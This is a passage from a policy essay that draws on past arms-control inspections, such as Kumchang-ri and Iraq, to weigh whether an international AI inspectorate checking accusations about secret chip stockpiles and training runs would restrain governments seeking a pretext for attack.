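The best-known cases may also make inspections look less effective than they are, because historians and official inquiries pay much more attention to wars than to crises that ended quietly. In August 1997 some American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismic data placed the event under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and by November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors who visited in May 1999 found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor, and the dispute faded.

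Neither case proves that checking prevented a war, since the United States might not have attacked anyway. The Kumchang-ri inspectors came from one of the parties, not from an international body. But both cases show that a serious accusation can end quietly when someone checks it.

Suppose, for example, that a government considers an attack in each of twenty crises, and inspectors are present in ten. Attacks follow in eight of the ten crises without inspectors and in four of the ten with them. A historian who studies only those last four attacks will find that an inspector's report played some part in each, and may conclude that inspections are dangerous, even though the inspectors halved the rate of attack.

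The bias can also make inspections look more effective than they are. Governments usually accept inspectors voluntarily when they have little to hide or when relations are fairly good, so inspections may be credited with a peace that would have lasted without them. Iraq, by contrast, accepted inspectors after losing a war. Without a list of similar crises with and without inspectors, including those that did not lead to an attack, nobody can say with confidence how often inspections prevent attacks. The failures show that misuse is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

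### When an AI inspectorate would restrain a government

Suppose Country B publishes an invoice showing that a reseller delivered 50,000 advanced chips to a secret site in Country A. If the invoice is forged, an inspectorate could probably show this by asking the manufacturer about the serial numbers, comparing the delivery date with customs records and visiting the address. Without an inspectorate, other governments would have to choose between Country B's invoice and Country A's denial, much as they had to judge Russia's dossier on Ukraine.

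The inspectorate would have to work faster than the IAEA could in 2003. The alleged 50,000 chips, if they exist, would need about 58 days to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while handing over and checking the Niger documents took 74 days. An AI agreement should therefore require a government to give inspectors its evidence within a few days of making a public accusation. If the government refuses, the inspectorate should say publicly that it has not seen the evidence.

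Country B would have most reason to care about the inspectors' findings if it needed other countries' help. A full embargo on chips and the machines that make them would require cooperation from the few countries that host the main suppliers, which could refuse to join after inspectors had exposed a false invoice. Country B would need much less help to sabotage a data centre or abandon its own limits. It also would not need to persuade the public to carry out a covert attack, so exposing a false story might not affect its decision.

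The inspectorate would also struggle with accusations that are too vague to check or that concern activity too small to detect. If Country B claimed that Country A had secretly trained a model well below the size that monitors can detect, inspectors might have to answer, as the CTBTO did in 2026, that they had found no evidence but could not rule it out. Each government could then quote the half of the answer that suited it. The inspectorate could reduce this problem by publishing, before any dispute, the size of the smallest undeclared training run it expects to detect.

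An accurate finding about a minor breach is more useful to a government seeking a pretext than a forged invoice, because nobody can expose it as false. Without an inspectorate, Country B would have to persuade others to trust its own spies, which the Iraq war made harder. With one, it could cite an official report that 800 chips were missing and add its own claims about a secret model. An AI inspectorate would probably make invented accusations less common, but it would also make exaggerated ones more convincing.

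Whether inspection restrains Country B in such a case depends partly on whether any finding would satisfy it. Before inspectors start looking for the 800 chips, Country B's partners should ask it what result would end the dispute. If Country B agrees to drop its demands once inspectors have found and counted the chips, a good report can prevent an attack. If it answers, as Cheney did about Iraq, that even full compliance would not be enough, more inspections will not satisfy it, and its partners should judge the attack on Country B's remaining aims.
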